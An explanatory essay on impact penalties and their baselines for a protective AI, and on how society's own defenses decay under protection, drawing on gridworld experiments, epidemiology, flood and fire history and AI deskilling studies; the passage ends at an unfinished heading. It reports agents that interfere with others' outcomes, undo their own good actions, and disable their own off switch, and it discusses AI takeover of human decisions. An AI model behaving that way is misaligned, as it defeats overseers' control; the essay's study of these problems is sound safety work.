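# Baseline drift when society comes to depend on a protective AI

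## What is an impact penalty, and why does it need a baseline?

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI system's reward in proportion to how much the system changes the world. It is one proposal for keeping a powerful AI safe. The penalty discourages large changes of any kind, so designers do not have to list everything the AI must avoid. They do need a baseline, which is a reference point for measuring how much the AI has changed the world. The usual choice is the world as it would be if the AI did nothing.

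The choice of baseline raises a particular difficulty for a protective AI, meaning one that should prevent catastrophes and otherwise leave the world alone. People under its protection may let their own defenses decline, including the skills, institutions, equipment and habits they would need to meet a threat without it. Each year it then becomes more disastrous for the AI to do nothing, and a limit that depends on the do-nothing world can loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it. This worsening of the baseline is called baseline drift.

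### The AI Nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), gives an early and fairly concrete picture of a protective AI. Goertzel argues that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, that nobody can realistically halt it, and that governments are too slow to watch over it. A vastly superhuman AI with reliably good values would solve the problem, but in Goertzel's view nobody knew how to build one. So Goertzel suggested a more modest machine, somewhat more intelligent than people (though Goertzel compares the gap to the one between humans and apes), with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to bring about a good Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence.

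Goertzel's Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, against rapidly raising its own intelligence, and against any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would also have to stay open to the suggestion that it had misread its instructions. Besides protecting people, it would help abolish disease and scarcity and block technologies that threatened its work. It would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary.

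The Nanny's departure was less firm than the metaphor suggests. If the hard problems were still unsolved after 200 years, Goertzel thought one obvious possibility was to launch the Nanny again for a couple of hundred more. His 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a Nanny that forestalls the Singularity forever. Even 200 years is long enough for a society to forget how it managed without the Nanny.

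In the LessWrong entry *Nanny AI*, TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg record an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems that stand in the way of an AI with good values. If they are right, a safe Nanny is not a much more modest goal than an AI with good values.

### Why anyone would want low impact

Low impact is an attempt to get around that objection. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, observe that harmless-sounding goals become dangerous as the AI pursuing them grows more powerful. An AI told to filter spam could shut down the internet, and one told to destroy cancer cells could kill the patient. Designers can add prohibitions to the goal, such as not killing or imprisoning anyone, but the list has to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein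 wanted an AI that does its job and changes little else, whatever the job is.

A protective AI seems especially prone to the problem they describe. Closing every biology laboratory and confining people to their homes might be the surest way to prevent a man-made pandemic, and an AI rewarded only for the absence of pandemics has no reason not to do this. Goertzel relied on the majority's opposition to restrain the AI, which requires it to predict what billions of people would think of each plan. An impact penalty would in principle rule out the lockdown simply because it is such a large change.

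*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, illustrates the aim with a challenge from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: have an AI put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate, and do nothing else. The field studies how to get an AI to meet that last condition.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, called this approach a minimalistic kind of value alignment. Human values are complicated, and Krakovna thought a general heuristic such as low impact might be simpler to capture. But Krakovna also said that a useful measure of impact probably has to contain some information about human preferences, and was unsure how much easier the approach would then be than teaching an AI what people value.

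### Two ways of writing the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the goal of a low-impact AI as

U = u − μR.

U is the quantity the AI maximizes. u is an ordinary score for the task, such as the amount of spam the AI catches. R is the penalty, which grows with the AI's impact, and μ (mu) is a scaling factor that sets how much low impact matters relative to the task. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper bound that the AI can easily get close to, while R has no bound. Otherwise a big enough gain on the task could outweigh any amount of damage.

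Suppose doing nothing scores u₀ on the task and has no impact, and the best possible score is uₘₐₓ. Then no plan with an R above (uₘₐₓ − u₀)/μ can beat doing nothing. This ceiling is an example of permitted impact, which is how much the AI may change the world before the penalty outweighs the gain.

R still needs some content. One of their proposals describes the world by millions or even billions of variables, among them the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write V(w) for the values that all these variables take in a possible world w, X for the event that the AI comes on, and ¬X for the event that it stays off. Then

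R = max over w of |P(V(w) given X) − P(V(w) given ¬X)|,

where P stands for probability. In words: find the description of the world whose probability depends most on whether the AI is on, and R is the size of that dependence. The hope is that an AI could not seize much power without disturbing some of the variables. To make "off" a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine the start signal running through a wire in an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it.

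Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, put the same idea into the terms of reinforcement learning, in which an AI (the "agent") learns by trial and error from a reward that it receives at every step. With the penalty, the reward at step t becomes

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the action the agent takes, and r is the reward for the task. The action leads to a new state, sₜ₊₁, while s′ₜ₊₁ (with the dash) is the baseline state at that same step. The deviation measure, d, expresses the difference between these two states as a number, and β (beta) has the same role as μ in the other formula. If an action earns a reward of 50 and β is 10, the net reward is positive as long as the action moves the world less than 5 units from the baseline. Halving β doubles the permitted impact.

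A penalty allows an agent to take irreversible actions when the reward is large enough, which a flat prohibition does not. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette. An agent that may never do anything irreversible can't break the eggs, even if its owner wants breakfast. Under a penalty, a large reward can justify breaking the eggs, while a small one, such as saving a few steps by walking through a vase, does not justify breaking the vase. This requires someone to choose the penalty's weight, β, well. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that designers who start with a heavy penalty and lower it step by step may go straight from an AI that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely.

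Once chosen, β and the rule d stay fixed, but most versions of the baseline s′ change as the world changes.

### Four baselines

Suppose a protective AI operates a flood gate upstream of a river town, and nobody else can work the gate. Closing it keeps the town dry but floods some farmland upstream of the gate. When the AI started, the town owned pumps and an old bridge. The council, reassured by the gate, soon sold the pumps. In year 2, the town built a school, which it would have done without the AI. In year 3, the AI closed the gate to stop a flood that would have carried off the bridge even if the town had kept its pumps. It is now year 5, the river is rising again, and the AI must decide whether to close the gate.

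| Baseline | What it is | The town in that baseline, year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | The world exactly as it was on the day of deployment, held still | Pumps, bridge, no school, river low |
| Never-deployed | The world as it would be today if nobody had ever switched the AI on | Pumps, school, no bridge, flood coming |
| Initial inaction | The world as it would be today if the AI had been there from the start but had done nothing | School, no pumps, no bridge, flood coming |
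| Stepwise inaction | The world that results if the AI, having acted until now, does nothing at the present step | School, bridge, no pumps, flood about to take the bridge |

The never-deployed baseline is the one Armstrong and Levinstein use. Later work mostly replaced it with an AI that is present and idle, which is easier to simulate. Lindner and colleagues observe in a footnote that the two differ slightly, because the mere presence of the AI can influence its surroundings. In the river town that slight difference is the pumps. (Even this is a simplification: after a flood in year 3 with the gate standing open, the council might have bought new ones.)

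Each baseline gives the AI different incentives. The starting-state baseline penalizes the AI for the school, even though the AI had no part in it. The AI could have avoided the penalty by stopping the town from building the school. This is called interference, which means keeping the world close to the baseline by stopping changes the AI did not cause.

Krakovna and colleagues built a small test of it in 2018, using a gridworld, a board of squares on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a human, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for getting to a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. With the starting-state baseline and a penalty for lost options, the trained agent knocked the sushi off, because eating the sushi can't be undone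 and so counted as damage. With either of the two inaction baselines, the agent left the sushi alone, because the human eats it in those baselines too.

The inaction baseline that runs from the start has a different fault. In the river town it contains no bridge, because without the AI's help the river would have destroyed the bridge in year 3. The standing bridge is therefore a deviation, and if the measure counts it, the AI is penalized again at every step. The AI could reduce the penalty by letting the river destroy the bridge after all. The never-deployed baseline has the same flaw. Undoing the effects of the AI's own actions to return to the baseline is called offsetting, and the 2018 paper tests for this too. A vase travels along a belt and will break at the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off, and should then stop. With the initial inaction baseline, many of the trained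 agents took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have without them.

The stepwise inaction baseline, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced, removes that incentive. It compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized once, when it moves the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. In the vase test, every penalty with this baseline performed well. But a one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase *on* a belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and from then on it will break even if the agent does nothing, so the baseline includes the breakage. The remedy is the inaction rollout, a forecast of what follows if the AI does nothing from a given state onward. The designers compare two such forecasts, one starting after the action and one starting after doing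 nothing. The flood gate requires this comparison because, if the high water needs two days to reach the town, the town looks the same for two days whether the gate is open or shut.

### Counting every change, or only losses

The deviation measure matters as much as the baseline. Several of the measures in this literature share one form, which Krakovna and colleagues write as a sum over things that have value:

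d(s; s′) = sum over x of wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)).

Each x is one source of value, Vₓ(s) is how much of it the actual state offers, Vₓ(s′) is how much the baseline offers, and wₓ is its weight. The choice of f determines which changes the measure counts. With f(z) = |z|, the absolute value, it counts every change, up or down. With f(z) = max(z, 0), known as truncation, it counts only losses.

Suppose the AI closes the gate in year 5 and the baseline is stepwise inaction, which here means leaving the gate open. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

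| | Gate open (baseline) | Gate closed (actual) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| Bridge | 0 | 8 | +8 |
| Homes | 2 | 8 | +6 |
| Farmland upstream | 6 | 2 | −4 |

With all weights set to 1, a measure that counts every change gives 5 + 8 + 6 + 4 = 23, most of which comes from the rescue. A measure that counts only losses gives 4, for the farmland, and adds no penalty for saving the town.

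That seems to favor counting only losses, but a losses-only measure misses any harm that still leaves things better than the baseline. If the AI managed the gate carelessly and the homes ended up at 3 instead of 8, the losses-only figure would stay at 4, because the open gate would have left them at 2. The worse things would be if the AI did nothing, the more damage the measure can miss.

Penalizing only losses and penalizing every change both have drawbacks. Krakovna and colleagues also ran an environment in which the agent can disable its own off switch. With the initial inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when they were penalized only for losses, but not when they were penalized for every change. This is probably because staying on gives the agent more options than the baseline does, and a penalty on losses ignores gains. However, penalizing every change can hinder desirable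 improvements. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and finds a costless way to capture carbon dioxide. The AI should do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it.

The scores in the table stand for what the townspeople have, but in the best-known measures, V stands for what the *agent* could still do. Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper, measures how many states of the world the agent can still reach and how quickly. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, measures how well the agent could still pursue a range of other goals. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the futures these methods protect are the agent's own options. The distinction rarely shows in a gridworld, because breaking a vase takes options from everyone in the room, including the agent. But if a town lost the ability to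 pump out its own cellars, a measure of the AI's options might not register the loss.

### From gridworlds to language models

These early experiments were small. The 2018 agents trained for 10,000 episodes on boards of a few squares, with a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) rewarded the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. The agent interfered with the sushi in every episode without a baseline, and never with one. An agent using a neural-network approximation of the method interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. The exact version ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. By then the team had come to prefer the initial inaction baseline, because the stepwise baseline misses some delayed effects even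 with rollouts.

For language-model agents, most work has since focused on other methods. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) surveys earlier work and lists simulated trials that expose risky actions, labels that mark a tool as destructive or read-only, and guards that block a dangerous call while the agent runs. The penalty is still used as a component. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks a version of attainable utility preservation fourth among five goals for an AI that accepts correction, below deference, access to the off switch and truthfulness but above the task itself. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines the stepwise inaction baseline with a penalty on negative effects only. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply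 the same form of penalty to language-model agents, with deferring or doing nothing as the baseline.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a study of language-model agents that do each other favors at the expense of an absent team, shows a simple version of the old trade-off. In trap scenarios, a penalty on harmful favors cut the harmful share from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the rate of favors from 77.5% to 70.5%, so the agents were safer partly because they helped less.

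### Why "do nothing" is the usual choice

The reference point has hardly changed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the side-effects literature as typically penalizing departures from a scenario in which the agent takes no action.

The usual reason for using a baseline is that it filters out outcomes the AI does not cause. Krakovna and colleagues say explicitly in their 2020 paper that the do-nothing policy need not be safe or effective. It can lead to bad outcomes, but the AI does not cause them, so they aren't side effects of its actions. Without the filter, the AI has a reason to interfere with whatever other people are doing. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna made the converse point that any difference from the world in which the AI does nothing counts as the AI's doing.

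The filter has known weaknesses. Krakovna said in the same interview that "doing nothing" is not well defined outside a gridworld. It can also be disastrous, as in the 2018 paper's example of an AI driving a car along a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the AI receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control is still an open problem.

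The river town is a harder case than the winding road, which was already winding before the AI took the wheel. An open gate is so dangerous in year 5 partly because the council sold its pumps in year 1, and it sold them because of the AI. The AI does not cause the rain, but it is much less clear whether it causes the town's helplessness, and the stepwise baseline filters out both. Naiff and Goel come close to this problem when they discuss offsetting. They write that reversing a change made long ago may do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. An AI that merely stops may do severe harm for the same reason. Once people have rearranged their lives around a gate that always closes, it is unclear what a comparison with the open gate still measures.

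## Why do people's own defenses decline under protection?

Three processes can make the loss of a protector more harmful with every year that the protection works. People's own defenses decay, as when the river town's council reasonably decides to sell the pumps and the crew that ran them retires. More people and property move into harm's way, as when families build on a meadow that used to flood. The hazard itself can also build up, because the small events that used to relieve it no longer happen.

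Disaster planners commonly estimate a loss by multiplying three quantities:

expected loss = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Hazard is how often and how severely the threat strikes, exposure is how much stands in its path, and vulnerability is the share of what is exposed that the threat would destroy. Each of the three processes raises what one of these factors would be just after the protector stopped working. Expected loss is the product of the three factors, so if each grew by 5% a year, the loss would grow by almost 16% a year and be about 4.3 times as large after ten years. This growth could not continue forever, because the share destroyed can't exceed 100%. In most real cases, one process accounts for most of the increase.

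### Immunity that nobody renewed

The World Health Organization announced the eradication of smallpox in December 1979, and countries stopped vaccinating against it. The vaccine had also protected people against mpox (formerly monkeypox), a disease caused by a related virus. People can catch mpox from wild animals or from each other.

In a 2010 study, Anne Rimoin and colleagues measured the subsequent rise in monkeypox in the central Democratic Republic of Congo. According to the review *Monkeypox Virus*, yearly incidence there rose roughly twentyfold, from 0.5 cases per 10,000 people in the 1980s to 11 per 10,000 in 2007. Rimoin's team attributed the increase to waning immunity. People who had received the smallpox vaccine decades earlier still had a fivefold lower risk than people who had not. Between 2010 and 2023, the country's yearly count of suspected cases rose from 2,200 to 15,000.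 It recorded about 60,000 suspected cases over that period, and 4.6% of the patients died.

Waning immunity can't be the whole explanation, though. Losing a vaccine that cuts a person's risk fivefold can directly account for at most a fivefold rise, even if everyone had it in the 1980s and nobody had it in 2007. The loss probably explains some of the remaining rise too, because vaccinated neighbors slow the spread of a disease. But *The Rise of Mpox in a Post-Smallpox World* (McQuiston, McCollum and colleagues, 2025) lists several other causes, including growing populations near the forest, reliance on wild animals for food, travel, sexual transmission and better detection of cases, though it still gives lost immunity a key role. The typical patient was four or five years old in the 1970s and 1980s, and the median age was 21 by the 2010s, which fits the loss of a vaccine that had once protected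 adults.

Immunity to smallpox fades slowly in any one person, but a population loses it faster because children born after 1980 never got the vaccine. In Nigeria, only about 10% of people had ever received it by 2016, and blood tests suggested that 2.6% of the population was immune. A society can lose a skill the same way, without anyone forgetting it, if the people who have it retire and nobody trains their successors.

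Ending smallpox vaccination was sensible because the disease was gone and the old vaccine was risky for people with weak immune systems. But the vaccine had also been holding back mpox, which hardly anyone was thinking about when the program ended. A town that drops a defense because an AI now handles one threat may likewise lose protection against others.

### Homes behind the levee

A levee is a raised bank that keeps a river off the land beside it. It stops small and medium floods, so the land stays dry for years and people build on it. When a flood tops or breaks the levee, there is much more to destroy. Geographers call this the levee effect, and the idea goes back to Gilbert White, who argued in the 1940s that American flood works were encouraging people to settle on flood plains.

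In 1993, the Mississippi and the Missouri broke levees and flooded large parts of the St. Louis region. Communities rebuilt many of the levees, some higher than before. In 2005, the geologist Nicholas Pinter reported in *Science* that the region had about 28,000 new homes on land that had been under water in 1993.

As a made-up example of the effect on risk, suppose that 100 homes stand on a flood plain with a 1 in 10 chance of flooding each year, and that a levee cuts the chance to 1 in 100. People then build another 900 homes because of the levee.

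| | Homes | Expected homes flooded per year, with the levee | Expected homes flooded per year, if the levee vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levee just built | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| After the town has grown | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

With the levee, expected damage is the same as before it was built, but it comes in rarer and larger disasters. Without the levee, expected damage would now be ten times what the original town faced. This doesn't make the levee a mistake, since the 900 new households presumably wanted to live there, and a town may accept some flood risk in return for the land. But the expected damage without the levee, shown in the last column, keeps growing as long as people keep building, even if residents are as good with sandbags as their grandparents were. Training and equipment would not reverse that growth.

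### Forests that did not burn

From 1935 into the 1970s, the United States Forest Service required crews to control every fire by 10 a.m. on the day after it was reported. Before the rule, frequent low fires had cleared needles, brush and young trees from the dry pine forests of the American West. Once crews put those fires out, this fuel built up.

The forest ecologist Malcolm North and colleagues compared surveys of the Sierra Nevada from 1911 with data from 2011. They reported in 2022 that the forests had become six to seven times as dense, while the average tree was half as large. Crowded small trees carry flames from the ground into the crowns of the big ones, so a fire that escapes the crews today can be far worse than most of the fires that earlier crews put out. Fire suppression is only partly responsible, since loggers also took many of the large trees and a warmer climate dries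 the fuel. Suppression matters less in wet or high forests, which rarely burned even before it began.

Wildfire differs from mpox and the levees because the protector's success increases the hazard itself. Even if firefighters were more skilled than ever and nobody had moved into the woods, a season without firefighters would still have become more dangerous. This isn't true of every hazard, since deflecting one asteroid does not make the next one bigger. It is harder to say how an AI that stops every small epidemic or minor cyberattack would affect the large ones, because many organizations discover their weak points through small attacks.

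The processes also differ in how quickly people can undo them. Vaccinating someone against mpox takes two doses a month apart, while thinning or deliberately burning the forests across a mountain range takes decades, and moving a suburb is even harder.

### Do doctors get worse after working with AI?

Vaccines, levees and fire crews are older forms of protection. With AI, researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of whether people who get used to an AI's help become worse at the same work without it.

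The best-known result comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied doctors who search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool.

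The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and reason for referral, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and less focused without it. If so, they probably lost a habit of attention in those three months rather than knowledge.

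There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the comparison. The clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors were busier and their patients were somewhat different. Detection rates also fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest at the start, which may be partly chance. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find, and that the overall detection rate of 25.7% was below the American target of 35%.

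With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without any AI a few months before. After adjustment, the difference was not statistically significant. If the AI helps at all, either the doctors had lost considerable skill or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, and suggest that trials of such tools may overstate the benefit because the tools weaken the performance of doctors in the unaided group. The second explanation is difficult to rule out. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in this study.

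A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

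| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds of a detection after using the AI were 0.93 times those before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range allows for a small loss but not for a fall as steep as the Polish one, as far as two different measures can be compared. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after the AI's introduction.

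The Norwegian result also has weaknesses. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 months of extra practice between the first phase and the last, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

Still, both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI every few days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that decides to stop using such a tool, but it would be less reassuring if a protective AI failed without warning, because a catastrophe could happen before people regain their concentration. The Polish design is more relevant to that situation.

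### Skills that people never learn

Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skills that an experienced doctor could lose. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. In mathematics sessions covering about 15% of the curriculum, the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned them to practice with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, a tutoring version set up with teachers' input to give hints, or only their notes and textbook.

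During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those who used a textbook without AI, and students with the tutor did 127% better. On the exam, the ordinary chatbot's users did 17% worse than the textbook group. Many of them had asked for solutions and copied them, and they did not notice that they had learned less. The tutor largely avoided this loss, but Bastani and colleagues point out that it did not produce a gain either, despite the 127% improvement in practice.

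In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that students learned more when they were allowed to use AI. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students in half of the sessions could use any AI tool. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, those students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

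How students used the AI seems to matter a great deal. Contractor and Reyes found from chat logs that students who mostly asked for explanations kept their gains, while students who had the AI do the writing produced better essays at first but lost that advantage when they had to write alone. The students chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too. Contractor and Reyes also mention an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant and then scored substantially worse on a test without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainee doctors performed better independently after training with AI, but the result comes from only six doctors.

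A protective AI is more like a chatbot that gives students the answer than like a tutor. If it works well, it stops a flood or an epidemic before anyone else has to act, so people get no practice at responding to one.

All of these experiments concern AI as an assistant or a teacher. None covers an AI used for protection, as in Project Glasswing, the 2026 program in which Anthropic gave selected organizations an AI model to help secure their software. A comparable test there would count the flaws the organizations' engineers can find without the model, before they get used to it and again a year later. Without such a measurement, the idea that their own ability declines is plausible but still a guess.

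### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to turn findings like these into a general theory. Their model has two quantities that change over time. H is human capability at some kind of work, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). D is the share of the work that people delegate to AI, also from 0 to 1. The equation for capability is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

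The left side is the speed at which capability changes. The first term on the right is learning, at rate α (alpha). People learn only from the work they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn faster when they already have some skill to build on, hence H, and more slowly as they approach full capability, hence 1 − H. The small number ε (epsilon), set at 0.01, lets people start again from nothing, for example through schooling. The second term is forgetting, at rate β (beta), and the term grows with the share of work people delegate.

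For a given D, capability settles where learning and forgetting balance. The arithmetic is easiest if α and β are equal, which is an assumption for illustration and not a finding. Capability then settles at these levels:

| Share of work delegated | Capability in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.02 |

People who delegate a fifth of the work lose a quarter of their skill, and those who delegate half lose nearly all of it. The decline is steep because people also learn more slowly as they lose skill.

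The other equation describes how much people delegate:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄.

K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. If the AI is better than the people, K − H is positive and they delegate more. If they are better, they take work back. γ (gamma) sets how strongly they respond. The last term is social pressure: D̄ is the average delegation in the population, and δ (delta) is the strength of its pull. If everyone is alike, D̄ equals D, and the equation simplifies to

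dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD].

Delegation grows whenever the bracketed term is positive, so people may hand work to an AI that is somewhat worse than they are if enough others already do. Their own skill then declines, the AI looks better by comparison, and they delegate more.

The equations have two stable outcomes as long as K is below 1. Depending on where a society starts, its people either keep full capability and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no capability. At K = 1, the outcome in which people keep their capability stops being stable. This matters for a protective AI, which people would presumably deploy because it does the job better than they can.

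The threshold near 0.85 appears when Park and colleagues simulate 100 individuals over 200 steps, with an AI that can take on 70% of the tasks. The equations alone do not produce it. The simulation also includes some random variation, which can tip people from independence into dependence before K reaches 1. With K below 0.80, the individuals' average capability stays above 0.80. At 0.85 it is 0.594, at 0.90 it is 0.162, and at 0.95 it is 0.045. Under other settings the threshold ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92. The name comes from ecology, where enriching the food supply of a prey species can destabilize both the prey and its predators, much as improving the AI destabilizes human skill in this model.

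Park and colleagues call dependence nearly irreversible and write that a society could need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation, because relearning starts at the rate αε, a hundred times slower than α. But relearning speeds up as skill returns. If people stop delegating altogether, D is 0 and the capability equation becomes dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H), which produces an S-shaped curve. Going from zero to half of full capability then takes about 4.6/α, not the 100/α that the starting rate would suggest. Their own check of recovery times supports this, with recovery taking 77.8 units of time when ε is 0.01 and 28 when ε is 0.25. That could still be far too long for a society that has just lost its protector, particularly where people learn slowly. Dependence lasts indefinitely in the model mainly because the AI stays available and people with little skill have no reason to stop using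 it.

In the simulations, people also keep more of their own capability when the AI sometimes fails. At K = 0.9, capability settles at 0.127 if the AI never fails. If it is unavailable 25% of the time, capability settles at 0.346, or 2.7 times as much, because people have to do the work themselves during outages. Required practice has a similar effect. In simulations with a 5% failure rate, capability is 0.159 without required practice, 0.305 when people do 20% of tasks without AI, and 0.528 when they do 40% without it.

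The claim that practice preserves 92% more capability comes from the 20% rule. The percentage is correct, but the baseline is so low that the result is still less than a third of full capability, well below the 0.5 that Park and colleagues treat as resilient. Letting a protector fail at random is also a strange way to keep people in practice if each failure could lead to a flood. Outages would have to happen when no threat is near, which would make them drills.

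The evidence behind the model is thin. Park and colleagues estimated a forgetting rate, β, for each of four fields (school exams, colonoscopy, navigation and flying) from a single observed decline. For colonoscopy, they took the relative fall of 21% in Budzyń's study, assumed it took 12 weeks, and calculated a β of about 0.02 per week. A different β would have fitted a fall of 5% or 50% just as well, so the match is not a test of the model, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that such fits are always exact. For flying, they treated the 38% of pilots who failed certain tasks as a 38% decline in average capability, which is a rough conversion.

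Park and colleagues' main test uses the mathematics scores of 15 countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, from 2003 to 2022. Their model has three parameters and accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 data points. But it uses each country's internet adoption to measure delegation. Internet use spread while many other things were changing in schools and families, and looking something up is different from having a machine do one's algebra. The pandemic could also explain part of the decline in scores. Park and colleagues correctly reply that scores were falling before it. The average for the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that runs the test, fell from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018. But it fell further to 472 by 2022, so more than half of the decline came in the interval that includes the pandemic.

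The school scores also test only the capability equation, because the researchers supplied the level of delegation as an input. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback between skill and delegation, which produces the threshold and the lock-in, remains untested, and they describe the threshold as a hypothesis. The model shows that a gradual improvement in a protector could cause an abrupt loss of skill, but it gives little reason to expect this at 0.85 or any other particular number.

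### Losing the authority to decide

A town may have working pumps and people who can run them, but no council used to deciding when to start them. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a RAND report, proposes a way to track this kind of loss using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions.

Moon and Boudreaux's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a matter if they agree. On a council of five that decides by majority, any three members form a decisive coalition, and it is minimal because two would not be enough. Moon and Boudreaux suggest watching how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

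They describe three ways AI can reduce human agency, which the river town can illustrate. The council might automate the decision about the gate, which removes people from it. It might give the AI a vote or a veto, after which every decisive coalition could have to include the AI. Or the AI might draw up the list of options and leave out buying new pumps. The council would still vote, and every minimal coalition would still consist of three people, so counting votes would not reveal the change. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything.

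In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not get their agency back. The AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complicated. The colonoscopy and classroom studies examine the second problem, the loss of skills. The model is a proposal for what to measure and doesn't show how much agency people have lost so far.

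### What people do with the time and money they save

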